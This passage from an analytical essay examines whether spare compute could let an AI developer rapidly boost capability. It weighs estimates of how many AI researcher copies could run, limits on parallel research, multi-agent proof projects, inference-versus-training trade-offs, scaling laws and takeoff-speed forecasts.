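Many recent models are sparse, meaning they use only a fraction of their weights on each token. Kimi K2.6 has 1 trillion weights but uses 32 billion at a time. The formula still works for the arithmetic, because the number of weights in use applies to both training and running and cancels as before. But the chips have to store all the weights, and when they serve many streams together, they have to fetch nearly all of them at every step. Dean guesses that a model with 16 trillion weights, using 2 trillion at a time, would cost about as much to run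 as an ordinary model with 8 trillion. If training doesn't become more expensive in the same way, the cluster can run a quarter as many copies as the formula predicts.

Reinforcement learning complicates the training side. In this later stage of training, a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that succeed, so the developer uses a lot of compute on generating text and 6ND no longer describes the total. A more general formula divides all the training compute, C, by the length of the run and by the compute per token:

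$$\frac{C}{2NT} \text{ tokens per second.}$$

Suppose the developer follows the 90 days of ordinary training with 90 days of reinforcement learning on the same cluster. Putting 15 trillion tokens and 180 days into the simple formula would give about 72,000 copies. That is half the right number, because the chips are the same and can still run as many copies as before. Reinforcement learning can change the number of researchers more than the number of copies, since it often teaches a model to write much more before it answers.

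Finnveden considered a case in which far more copies could run. If a system could learn only from the results of hour-long tasks, and each task counted as a single piece of training data, training would take thousands of times as much compute. He calculated that a cluster able to train a model with 100 trillion weights this way in three months could process about a trillion tokens per second. But that training run would take more than 10³³ FLOP, millions of times more than any developer has used, so this is hardly a realistic way to get more copies.

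### Customers and experiments

Chan and colleagues reached 20 million by assuming that OpenAI uses all its inference chips for research, which would mean switching off ChatGPT. OpenAI could do that in an emergency, but it would lose most of its revenue, and customer demand is growing. Epoch AI found that token use at Google and across the industry was growing about tenfold a year, while the number of tokens that the world's chips could generate from a model of fixed size was growing about 3.4-fold. Anthropic had already reduced some customers' usage limits at busy times.

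Dean expects developers to use much less of their compute for running AI researchers, even when those researchers are very good. In his forecast for 2027, the leading company uses 6% of its compute to run them, compared with 35% for experiments and 20% for producing training data. He reasons that the company would soon have plenty of researchers but not enough compute for the experiments they wanted to do, so adding more researchers would waste chips.

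Epoch AI put inference at about 44% of OpenAI's compute in 2025. If OpenAI used 6% of its compute to run AI researchers, rather than that 44%, Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million would fall to about 2.7 million. The lower figure seems more useful for predicting what a developer would do, though the 6% comes from a scenario, not any company's plans.

### If an expert-level system costs far more to run

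All these counts assume that a system as good as an expert researcher would need about as much compute to run as today's models, an assumption Chan and colleagues state for their own estimate. Their tenfold margin of error doesn't cover the possibility that it would need much more. The system might be a larger model, or it might have to think for much longer about each problem. Such differences can be large. Ord notes that OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model with 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model.

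The number of researchers falls in direct proportion to the cost of a researcher-day:

| Compute per researcher-day, compared with today's models | All of OpenAI's inference chips | Range | 6% of OpenAI's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 20 million | 2 million to 200 million | 2.7 million |
| 10 times | 2 million | 200,000 to 20 million | 270,000 |
| 100 times | 200,000 | 20,000 to 2 million | 27,000 |
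| 10,000 times | 2,000 | 200 to 20,000 | 270 |

Some forecasters use an older method of estimating AI workforces, which divides the available compute by what the human brain would need. Epoch AI takes that need to be 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP a day would support only about 100,000 workers. That is close to the number in the third row and one seventieth of Epoch AI's own median. This is weak evidence that each AI worker will need more compute, because nobody knows the brain's figure with any precision and a model doesn't have to use as much compute as a brain. But it does show that predicting a workforce of about 100,000 isn't especially strange.

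A hundredfold rise in cost would also change who would want to use the system. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour's worth of debugging for $1 to $10, while a software engineer might earn $50 to $100. At 100 times the cost, the same work would be $100 to $1,000. Few companies would pay that for ordinary programming, but an AI developer might well pay it for research, where good people are scarce and already cost much more than $100 an hour.

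Whether costs are rising is disputed. Ord argues, in essays introduced in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, that most recent gains in reasoning have come from using much more compute each time a model runs, and that the cost of AI agents may be rising even faster than the length of the tasks they can do. A reply, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting…*, compares the cost of using models and people for the same work. It found that the ratio of AI cost to human cost had not increased for tasks of the length that each successive frontier model completes half the time. Among tasks that models completed, longer ones did not have higher ratios than shorter ones. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of task that models could manage doubled about every three months.

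The reply is the better evidence on whether AI is becoming expensive relative to people, because a longer task costs more whoever does it. If the pattern continues, the first expert-level systems will be cheap and the top row of the table will be roughly right. But the comparison covers only tasks that models can already do. The first system to do a leading researcher's job may well need an unusually large amount of inference compute, because nobody has yet found a cheaper way.

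Even after a hundredfold rise, OpenAI's inference chips could do the work of 200,000 researchers if used entirely for research, many times the number OpenAI employs. But if the estimate of tokens per researcher-day is also ten times too low, and OpenAI uses only 6% of its compute to run the system, it would have the equivalent of about 2,700 researchers, no more than the research staff of a large AI company.

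## What more copies, higher speed and longer thinking add

Even 2,700 AI researchers would be a large workforce, but premise 2 also requires that a developer can turn that workforce into capability at a useful rate. Without retraining the model, the developer can give copies separate jobs, have many copies share one job, run each copy faster, or spend more compute on each problem. It can combine these, but a chip used to speed up one copy can't run another at the same time.

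### Separate copies on separate jobs

If a company has 10,000 unrelated software bugs, 10,000 copies can take one each. No copy has to wait for another, so twice as many copies do twice as much work, until the company runs out of bugs worth fixing. Each bug still takes just as long to fix, and a bug too hard for a single copy stays unfixed.

The output is also useful only if somebody can act on it. Naam (2026) notes in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. Experiments need their own chips, which may explain part of the gap, and counting experiments misses any improvement in their quality. Still, the gap is a good reason not to treat tokens as a measure of research.

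### Many copies on one job

Most big jobs include steps that have to wait for earlier steps. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out how severely this limits the gain from extra processors, and the same arithmetic applies to copies of a model. If a share *s* of the job must happen in sequence and *n* copies divide the rest perfectly, then

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{s + (1-s)/n}$$

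Suppose a job would take one copy 100 hours, and 5 of those hours are sequential. A million copies could do the other 95 hours of work in about a third of a second, but the job would still take 5 hours. That is a 20-fold speed-up, the most that adding copies can achieve.

| Copies | 1% sequential | 5% sequential | 25% sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 50 | 17 | 3.9 |
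| 1,000 | 91 | 19.6 | 4.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 20 | 4.0 |

If 5% of the work must be done in sequence, the first thousand copies provide nearly all of the benefit. Amdahl's law assumes a job of fixed size, but an organisation with more workers often takes on a bigger job, and the sequential part may be a smaller share of it. On the other hand, the law leaves out the time workers spend telling each other what they have done.

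Computer-checked mathematics is among the easiest kinds of intellectual work to divide. Mathematicians can state a theorem precisely before anyone has proved it, so one agent can use the theorem in a later argument while another is still proving it. A computer then checks every piece, so the agents don't have to trust each other's work.

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, but mathematicians had expected it to take years to rewrite a proof of this kind in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step. Dozens of AI agents did it in 11 days, writing about 6 billion tokens, with occasional high-level instructions from one researcher. Their first attempts failed because the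 agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform that mapped which theorems depended on which, so that each agent could see what to prove next.

The company Axiom Math then did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents, which finished in 24 days. The agents began with a blueprint of milestones, as Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, but the project had to work around a faulty published argument.

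Both results are impressive, but human mathematicians had already found the ideas and largely divided the work into steps. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, thinks the Fermat result shows only what formalisation can now do, and nothing about mathematics itself.

A rerun of the Fermat project used more agents, but other changes make it hard to tell how much the extra agents added. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents, one leading and 999 helping, reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without a researcher steering them. That was about nine times faster than the first team. But the agents also ran a newer model, and Anthropic gave them a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results that the first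 team had already proved.

The token counts help separate these effects. One factor of three came from the larger team needing only a third as many tokens, probably thanks to the better model and the head start. The other came from the team writing tokens about three times as fast in total, although it was at least ten times as large. Each agent averaged only about 19 tokens per second, so the agents probably spent much of their time waiting, perhaps for Lean to check their work.

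The agents also needed hardware other than AI chips. When Anthropic put 100 agents on one shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or ordinary processing power ran out. It solved the problem by giving each agent its own virtual machine and having all the agents share a database.

Large teams of agents have also produced new mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that an internal system proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time, settling a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. The system used 10,000 agents for 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). That is about a century of agent time. But it's hard to know how much the size of the team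 mattered without a comparable run by a smaller team.

How the work is organised also matters. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they must work as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. The first arrangement suits a proof made up of precisely stated theorems very well, but an open-ended research programme often needs the second.

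### Is there a ceiling on parallel research?

Standard economic models of research, unlike Amdahl's law, put no upper limit on how much adding researchers can speed up progress. They assume that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. If progress rises with the square root of the number of researchers, for instance, a million times as many would make it 1,000 times as fast. Economists are uncertain about the exponent, which is one half in this example, but the models have no limit whatever its value.

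Trammell thinks this is implausible (*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, 2026, a summary of his paper *The bounded parallelizability of R&D*). He gives the example of doubling the productivity of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do it in ten minutes, because somebody has to identify, implement and test each improvement, and the factory would probably need several rounds of this.

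He therefore adds a quantity he calls parallelization technology, meaning whatever lets people or machines divide research, coordinate it and combine the results. Whichever is scarcer, researchers or this technology, limits the effective amount of research. Trammell thinks researchers have usually been scarcer so far, but that could change if automation suddenly supplied millions of them.

He sees two main bottlenecks in AI research. The first is the serial depth of experiments. Each step of a training run needs the result of the step before, so more chips allow more runs in parallel but can shorten each run only up to a point. The second is coordination, because a million AI researchers would each need something useful to do and would have to learn from each other's results quickly enough to avoid repeating them.

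Copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than people, because they can exchange code and experiment logs without onboarding. Trammell thinks switching from human to machine researchers could therefore bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together productively. This supports the compute overhang argument, which requires only a one-time gain.

Progress after the jump depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves. If it improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard models still hold. If it lags behind the workforce but outpaces technology in general, progress still explodes, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

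Trammell expects that automated research will probably produce an explosion despite such limits. But he argues that forecasters have left out a number they need, and that hardly anyone has tried to measure it. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model more efficient to train, and comparing how far they get in a fixed time.

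The limit on how many copies a developer can use productively could matter more than the uncertainty about how many it can run. If a developer can use only 10,000 AI researchers productively, it makes little difference whether it has the chips for 200,000 or for 20 million, though it could use the remaining chips to make those 10,000 faster or better.

### Running each copy faster

Higher speed shortens work whose steps must be done in order, which adding copies can't do. This addresses Sandberg's worry that 10,000 people working for one year may not match 1,000 people working for ten. A researcher who thinks ten times as fast fits ten years of thinking into one year, and every step can build on the one before.

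This speed reduces the developer's total output, and the 30-fold speed-up in Dean's example reduced it greatly. Smaller speed-ups are already on sale. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces a fast mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times faster for twice the price, or $80 instead of $40 per million output tokens.

The two methods also work together. In the example with 5% sequential work, running the sequential part 2.5 times faster would raise the maximum speed-up from 20-fold to 50-fold, assuming that part consists entirely of thinking.

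Faster thinking often doesn't speed up a project by the same factor, because some of the time goes to waiting for experiments. Suppose thinking takes up 80% of a project and waiting takes up 20%. Thinking 30 times faster then makes the project 4.4 times faster, and even instant thinking could only make it 5 times faster. A mathematician has little to wait for, while a biologist may wait months for cells or animals to grow. AI research is somewhere in between. Small experiments can finish in minutes, but Chan and colleagues list long training runs among the things that could hold progress back even with a much better workforce.

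Running a copy faster also doesn't by itself improve its answer to a given question, because the copy takes the same steps in less time. To get a better answer, the developer has to let it take more steps.

### Thinking for longer

A reasoning model that writes out more intermediate steps can break a problem into parts, notice its mistakes and try a different approach. Ord has estimated that a hundredfold increase in inference compute typically raised the scores of 2024 and 2025 reasoning models on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, from about 20% to about 80%. This is roughly nine percentage points for each doubling, but the last doubling alone adds about 50 times as much compute as the model needed to reach 20%.

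Ord found a similar rise for several models and benchmarks, though some stopped improving before they reached 80%. He read part of his evidence off charts from which OpenAI had removed the compute figures, so the numbers are approximate. The models are also now one or two generations old.

Similar evidence supports his view that reasoning models owe most of their gains to longer thinking. Developers usually make these models by training an ordinary language model with reinforcement learning. In one early comparison, this training improved the model only a little when its reasoning stayed the same length, and letting it write about 30 times as much improved it more.

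Training enabled the model to use those extra steps productively. The original model might not have done equally well if its developer had just let it write 30 times as much. A developer with a new system and plenty of spare chips may therefore find that performance stops improving once the system's reasoning gets much longer than its training prepared it for.

Longer reasoning is also less likely to help when the hard part is taking in the information. A model that has misread a picture, for example, may keep reasoning from the wrong information.

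### Many attempts and a way to choose

Instead of one long attempt, a developer can make many separate ones and keep the best. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and a 99% chance in 500. With 100,000 attempts, even a success rate of 1 in 100,000 gives a 63% chance. Spare compute can therefore make a weak solver look like a strong one, unless its chance of success is exactly zero.

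But someone or something has to pick out the right answer. A computer can check a Lean proof. Without such a check, the developer might choose the most common answer, which helps only if the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one. Suppose the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time. Ten attempts will include at least one right answer 97% of the time, but the more attempts the developer counts, the more likely the wrong answer is to win the vote.

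So this method suits proofs, puzzles and programs with good tests. It's much less useful for deciding which research direction to take, because finding out whether the choice was right can take years.

### Exchanging training compute for inference compute

Training and thinking can both improve performance, so developers can use more of one and less of the other. Andy Jones measured this trade-off in 2021 using the board game Hex. He trained programs modelled on AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned by playing against itself and searched through possible continuations before each move, and varied how much they searched. Each tenfold increase in training let a program play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, until there was no search left to cut. Better training improved the program's first guesses, so it had to examine fewer moves.

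Jones's result corresponds to an exchange rate of about 0.85, not far from the 0.7 in Ord's rule of thumb for language models. Under Ord's rule, ten times the pre-training compute has the same effect as about 27 times the inference compute.

Reinforcement learning has improved models much less per unit of compute. Ord estimates that ten times as much reinforcement learning helped about as much as letting the model think three times as long. For example, OpenAI's o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on software engineering and science benchmarks. How much a developer loses by using its chips for thinking instead of training therefore depends a lot on the kind of training.

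The hypothetical developer described earlier, with enough chips to run 10,000 copies, could put them all to work on a single problem. Under Ord's rule, using 10,000 times the inference compute would improve performance as much as using about 630 times the pre-training compute. Each GPT model up to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the one before, so on that problem the developer would get the performance of a model more than one generation ahead. At 0.5, the lowest exchange rate Ord considers, the gain would be one generation.

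Nobody should rely on the rule over such a large range, and it applies only to problems where longer reasoning or repeated attempts help. But it does suggest that the developer could use spare compute to preview a stronger system's performance on a few very valuable questions while its other problems wait. Getting that performance across all its work would take either far more chips or a better model.

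### Agents that share results compared with agents that don't

Independent attempts need no coordination, so it isn't obvious that agents should talk to each other. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with equal numbers of agents working independently, each with the same model and budget. Team members had no assigned roles, but they could post results and failures to a shared log and were instructed to start with different approaches.

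The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models easily beat, because teamwork could not improve on a model that already solved everything. For each of 25 games, they ran 64 single agents, 20 teams of three and 20 teams of five. A game counted as solved if any member of the group cleared every level.

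| Agents | Solved by the team | Solved by independent agents | Independent agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 13 |
| 5 | 8.0% | 2.2% | 33 |

Teams also used more compute than the same number of independent agents, writing nearly twice as many tokens. But pools of independent agents large enough to match the teams' performance still needed 3.8 to 4.9 times as many tokens as the teams.

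On one game, single agents failed in all 64 trials, while teams of five succeeded 65% of the time. Those 64 failures are compatible with a single-agent success rate of up to about 4.6%, but even at that rate, at least one of five independent agents would succeed only about a fifth of the time. When the researchers gave one agent as many moves as the whole team, it still succeeded at most 10% of the time, and that was on an earlier level. For this model and game, sharing results helped much more than a longer attempt.

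But when compute was scarce, a team of five agents splitting one agent's budget did worse than a single agent with the whole budget. Each agent needs enough compute to find something worth sharing. Teams also did no better than independent attempts in a small test on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks where the agents had no reliable way to rank partial solutions.

Teams also did better on longer research problems. In one, agents had 96 hours to write the smallest program that could recognise handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. The best of four independent agents reached 3,160 bytes, while a team of four reached 1,957, which beat the best known human entry of 2,461. There were few trials, though, and the result may not extend to tasks that lack such a clear score.

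Park and colleagues' results are encouraging for premise 2, but they only go up to five agents. Naam, by contrast, argues that adding many more agents mostly adds speed, and that the gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. Both could be right if a few cooperating agents gain a lot but adding a thousand more helps little. Testing this would require running Park and colleagues' comparison with hundreds or thousands of agents.

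### Shared blind spots and shared discoveries

All copies of a model have the same weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed about it. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that deep breakthroughs are more likely to come from groups of AI agents that think differently from one another.

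Correlated errors can greatly reduce the benefit of running more copies. Suppose many copies estimate how well a new training method will work, and the developer averages their estimates. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.1, which is quite low, the average of a million estimates is only as accurate as the average of 10 independent ones. The equivalent number of independent estimates follows the same formula as the speedup in Amdahl's law, with the correlation in place of the sequential share.

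Proponents can reply that identical copies don't always do the same thing, and that once one copy has a good idea, all of them can use it. Park and colleagues describe a task in which agents, all copies of the same model, wrote programs to pack irregular shapes into a rectangle. One agent proposed placing each piece where it would touch as many others as possible, but its own version was slow and the score barely moved for half an hour. A second agent rebuilt the method from the first agent's message and made it fast enough to work. A third extended it to reward contact with the rectangle's walls, and the team beat the best previous score.

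Copies can easily share messages and code, but what they learn is harder to share when it is stored in their weights. A developer can train one copy on a new task and load its new weights into all the others. But training on one task can make a model slightly worse at others, so it would be difficult to combine what a million separately trained copies had learned.

Sharing also can't spread an idea that no copy has. In Park and colleagues' main test, the teams of five never solved 21 of the 25 games. And copies can spread mistakes as easily as discoveries. Park and colleagues cite earlier studies in which agents deferred to an incorrect majority, or settled on a compromise between a member who knew the answer and others who didn't.

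The reply is therefore strongest where agents can test an idea with little time or compute, as in much of programming and mathematics and in small machine-learning experiments. One success among thousands of copies is then enough, because the others can confirm it and build on it. Shared blind spots remain a serious problem for judgements that agents can't check quickly, including which large experiments are worth running. Trammell thinks developers may eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, because they can alter a neural network far more easily than a brain. This would require further training, since running more copies of the same weights doesn't add that variety.

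## What a larger training run adds

Running more copies of a system, or letting each copy think for longer, doesn't change its weights. To get better weights, a developer has to train the system further or train a successor. The hypothetical developer with 100,000 chips could give one 90-day run five times the training compute of its current system. Judging by its 2024 spending, OpenAI could have made a $100 million run about twelve times larger by pausing its other research for three months. Whether such a run satisfies premise 2 depends on how much capability the extra compute adds.

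### How error falls as training grows

During training, software scores each prediction by how much probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers call the average score the loss, and a lower loss means less error. A scaling law is a fitted formula that links the loss to the model's size, its training text and therefore its training compute. The best known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights:

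$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The researchers estimate the other letters from the data. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. The second term is the extra error from the model having only N weights, and the third is the extra error from training it on only D tokens. Both shrink as the model and its training text grow, but more and more slowly.

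Training takes about 6ND FLOP, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens of training text, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute must choose between a larger model and more text. Earlier guidance was to use ten times the compute to train a model with 5.5 times the weights on only 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They tested this by training a model, Chinchilla, with a quarter of the weights of an older model, Gopher, on over four times the text. Both models used the same amount of compute, and Chinchilla clearly did better.

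The constants they published for the formula were wrong, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a chart and fitted the formula again. The original fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding had made the published constants worse still. Before rounding, the 2022 fit was

$$L = 1.693 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.339}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.285}}$$

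and the corrected fit is

$$L = 1.817 + \frac{482.0}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

The correction also resolved a contradiction. Under the 2022 constants, Chinchilla should have been trained on about 70 tokens of text per weight, but Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20. The corrected constants give about 20.

Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. If a developer increases weights and text equally from there, the two fits give these losses:

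| Training compute | 2022 fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| 10 times as much | 1.854 | 1.921 |
| 1,000 times as much | 1.773 | 1.863 |
| Unlimited | 1.693 | 1.817 |

On the corrected fit, the loss falls by 2.7% with ten times the compute and by 5.6% with a thousand times, compared with 3.5% and 7.7% on the 2022 fit. Part of the loss is unavoidable for any model. Ten times the compute removes about a third of the rest, and a thousand times removes about 70%.

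These numbers are a better guide to past training runs than to future ones. Developers have changed their methods since 2022, and the bottom rows lie far beyond the models that Hoffmann and colleagues used for the fit. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula, when fitted to small training runs, predicted larger runs less accurately as the gap in compute grew.

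### Why a small fall in error can matter a lot or hardly at all

The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with whether a system can design an experiment. Training with ten times Chinchilla's compute lowers the loss by 0.053. If the improvement is the same on every token, the model gives each correct token about 5% more probability, for example 42% instead of 40%, which few users would notice.

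The same drop in average loss could also come entirely from one token in fifty. The probability of the correct token would then rise about 14-fold in those places, for example from 5% to 70%. If those tokens include the steps on which a proof or a program depends, the new model would be far better at mathematics and programming.

Small improvements also add up over long tasks. If any mistake means failure, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 90% of 10-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks. If a larger training run cuts its mistakes by a third, it completes 94% of the short tasks and 51% of the long ones. Someone who tests it only on short tasks will see little change.

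The same improvement in a model adds few points to its score on a test that is far too easy or far too hard for it, and many on a test of the right difficulty. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing scale avoids this problem, because none has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree always represents the same change in temperature. Any figure for the capability gained per unit of compute therefore depends partly on the choice of test.

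### Measured gains from more training compute

Three recent estimates are still useful because they measure different things. The first uses the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR of how long a person would need for the software tasks that a system completes 50% of the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) puts GPT-4's time horizon at about 4 minutes.

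Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in a family share nearly the same methods, so most of the difference between them should come from compute. The researchers found that the time horizon rises roughly as training compute to the power 0.454, so ten times the compute multiplies it by 2.8. At that rate, with the same methods and a thousand times the compute, GPT-4's time horizon of 4 minutes would have become about an hour and a half.

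The second estimate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which puts 38 benchmarks and 179 models on one scale. Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the best models had been improving by about 0.55 a year. Ten times the training compute adds about 0.39, or roughly eight months of progress at that rate.

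*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyzes the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. It finds that, after adjusting for release date and developer, ten times the compute roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%.

| Measure | 5 times the compute | 10 times | 1,000 times |
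|---|---|---|---|
| Length of task completed half the time | 2.1 times longer | 2.8 times longer | 23 times longer |
| Combined benchmarks, as months of progress at the 2025 rate | 6 | 8 | 25 |
| MMLU-Pro, starting from 50% | 63% | 69% | 91% |

These estimates only partly separate the effect of compute from other causes. Ho and colleagues relied on three Llama families with four models each, and the effect of compute was two thirds larger in one family than in another. As a result, they could say only that better algorithms contribute between 0.1 and 0.5 to the yearly gain of 0.55, or about a fifth of it to nearly all. Whitfill and colleagues had just two model families, inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and saw signs that the gains were levelling off for the largest models.

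Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to compute, which is much more favourable to the compute overhang argument. But their data end in March 2025, and their comparison of the best models starts with Llama 2, although the stronger GPT-4 was already available. Starting with a weaker model probably exaggerates how much compute had to grow to reach the later scores. Developers with big budgets also tend to have better data and engineers, and statistical adjustments can't fully separate those advantages from the effect of compute. The study also found that, even within one company, some models got 40 times as much out of their compute as others.

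Reasoning models make it even harder to separate the causes of AI progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three of four measures after these models appeared, but developers had begun using more inference compute and more reinforcement learning at about the same time. Scale may also account for some of the apparent gains from better algorithms, since certain algorithmic improvements work better in larger models.

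Even so, the estimates roughly suggest that a developer could use five to twelve times the training compute by rearranging its own chips, and that this would improve the AI as much as about six to nine months of recent progress, in a run that might take three months. That would be a valuable lead over competitors, but much smaller than a jump from human ability to far beyond it. A thousand times the compute would add about two years of progress, and no developer has that much to spare.

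### The chimpanzee comparison

An average gain per tenfold increase could be misleading if a small increase somewhere along the way has an enormous effect. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think this is probable. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page in the book's online supplement, compares AI to a nuclear chain reaction, where a smooth change in one quantity can abruptly change the result. The reaction dies out if each neutron releases slightly less than one more on average, but grows explosively if each releases slightly more than one.

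The main example in *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?* is the human brain. According to the paper, a chimpanzee's brain is about a quarter the size of a human's but otherwise very similar, and the human brain has no extra part that accounts for the difference in ability. Yet humans have walked on the moon, and someone who could examine only the brains would have had trouble predicting which species could do it. If AI has a similar threshold, developers could cross it with an ordinary increase in training compute, without knowing beforehand that they would.

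Tom Davidson points out in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* that humans have at most about twice as long to learn as chimpanzees do, whereas developers who follow the Chinchilla result and make a model three times bigger also train it on three times as much text. Making a model bigger might therefore add more intelligence than making a brain bigger by the same factor.

However, a brain four times bigger that learns for up to twice as long corresponds to four to eight times the training compute, and developers have already made many increases of that size. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2, and the largest runs today use hundreds of times as much as Chinchilla. Together these increases have changed AI enormously, but no single fourfold step has changed it as much as the step from chimpanzee to human seems to have changed primates. The threshold may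 still be ahead, but most steps of this size so far have not crossed one.

The change in brains also didn't produce the results by itself. People have had brains of about the modern size for hundreds of thousands of years, and they lived by hunting and gathering for nearly all that time. They got to the moon because language let each generation keep what earlier ones had learned and add to it. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves note, in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, that the change from pre-industrial to industrial civilisation was even faster than the one from chimpanzee to human. Brains hardly changed during industrialisation.

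Language models start with language and much of what humanity has written, so they have already had most of this benefit. They could still gain a lot if they became good enough to make discoveries, keep them and build on them without people. That would be a threshold in how knowledge accumulates, and a larger training run might help a system reach it. But the size of primate brains is little help in estimating how large the run would have to be.

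AI companies also select for different things than evolution did. Natural selection favoured animals that left more descendants, and being slightly better at physics didn't help a chimpanzee do that. Humans began to do physics using abilities that had evolved for other purposes, so a big jump in scientific ability is less surprising. AI developers test their models on mathematics and programming at every stage, train them to improve and sell whatever works, so useful abilities should appear earlier and grow more gradually.

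Davidson also objects that the chimpanzee comparison treats intelligence as a single quantity. AI systems are already superhuman at some tasks and poor at others, so they may do a large share of human work long before they can do the rest. The comparison remains a good reason not to assume that a smooth curve will have smooth consequences. It is much weaker as a forecast, because it doesn't show whether reaching the threshold would take five times today's compute or a million times.

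### Davidson's model of the transition

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, tries to estimate how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive work, weighted by its economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of it. "Readily" means that doing so would be profitable and take less than a year of reorganisation.

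The method is to estimate how much more effective compute a developer needs to train the second kind of AI than the first, then divide that gap by the speed at which effective compute grows. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times as much, but he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible.

The evidence behind the guess is weak, as he acknowledged. He judged from GPT-2 and GPT-3 that two more 300-fold improvements might be enough, which suggests a factor of about 100,000. Data on human brains suggest a smaller factor. A 10% larger brain seems to add about 5 IQ points, and "extrapolating heroically", he estimated that a brain ten times larger would add about 120. A model ten times larger needs about a hundred times the training compute, so this suggests a factor of about 100.

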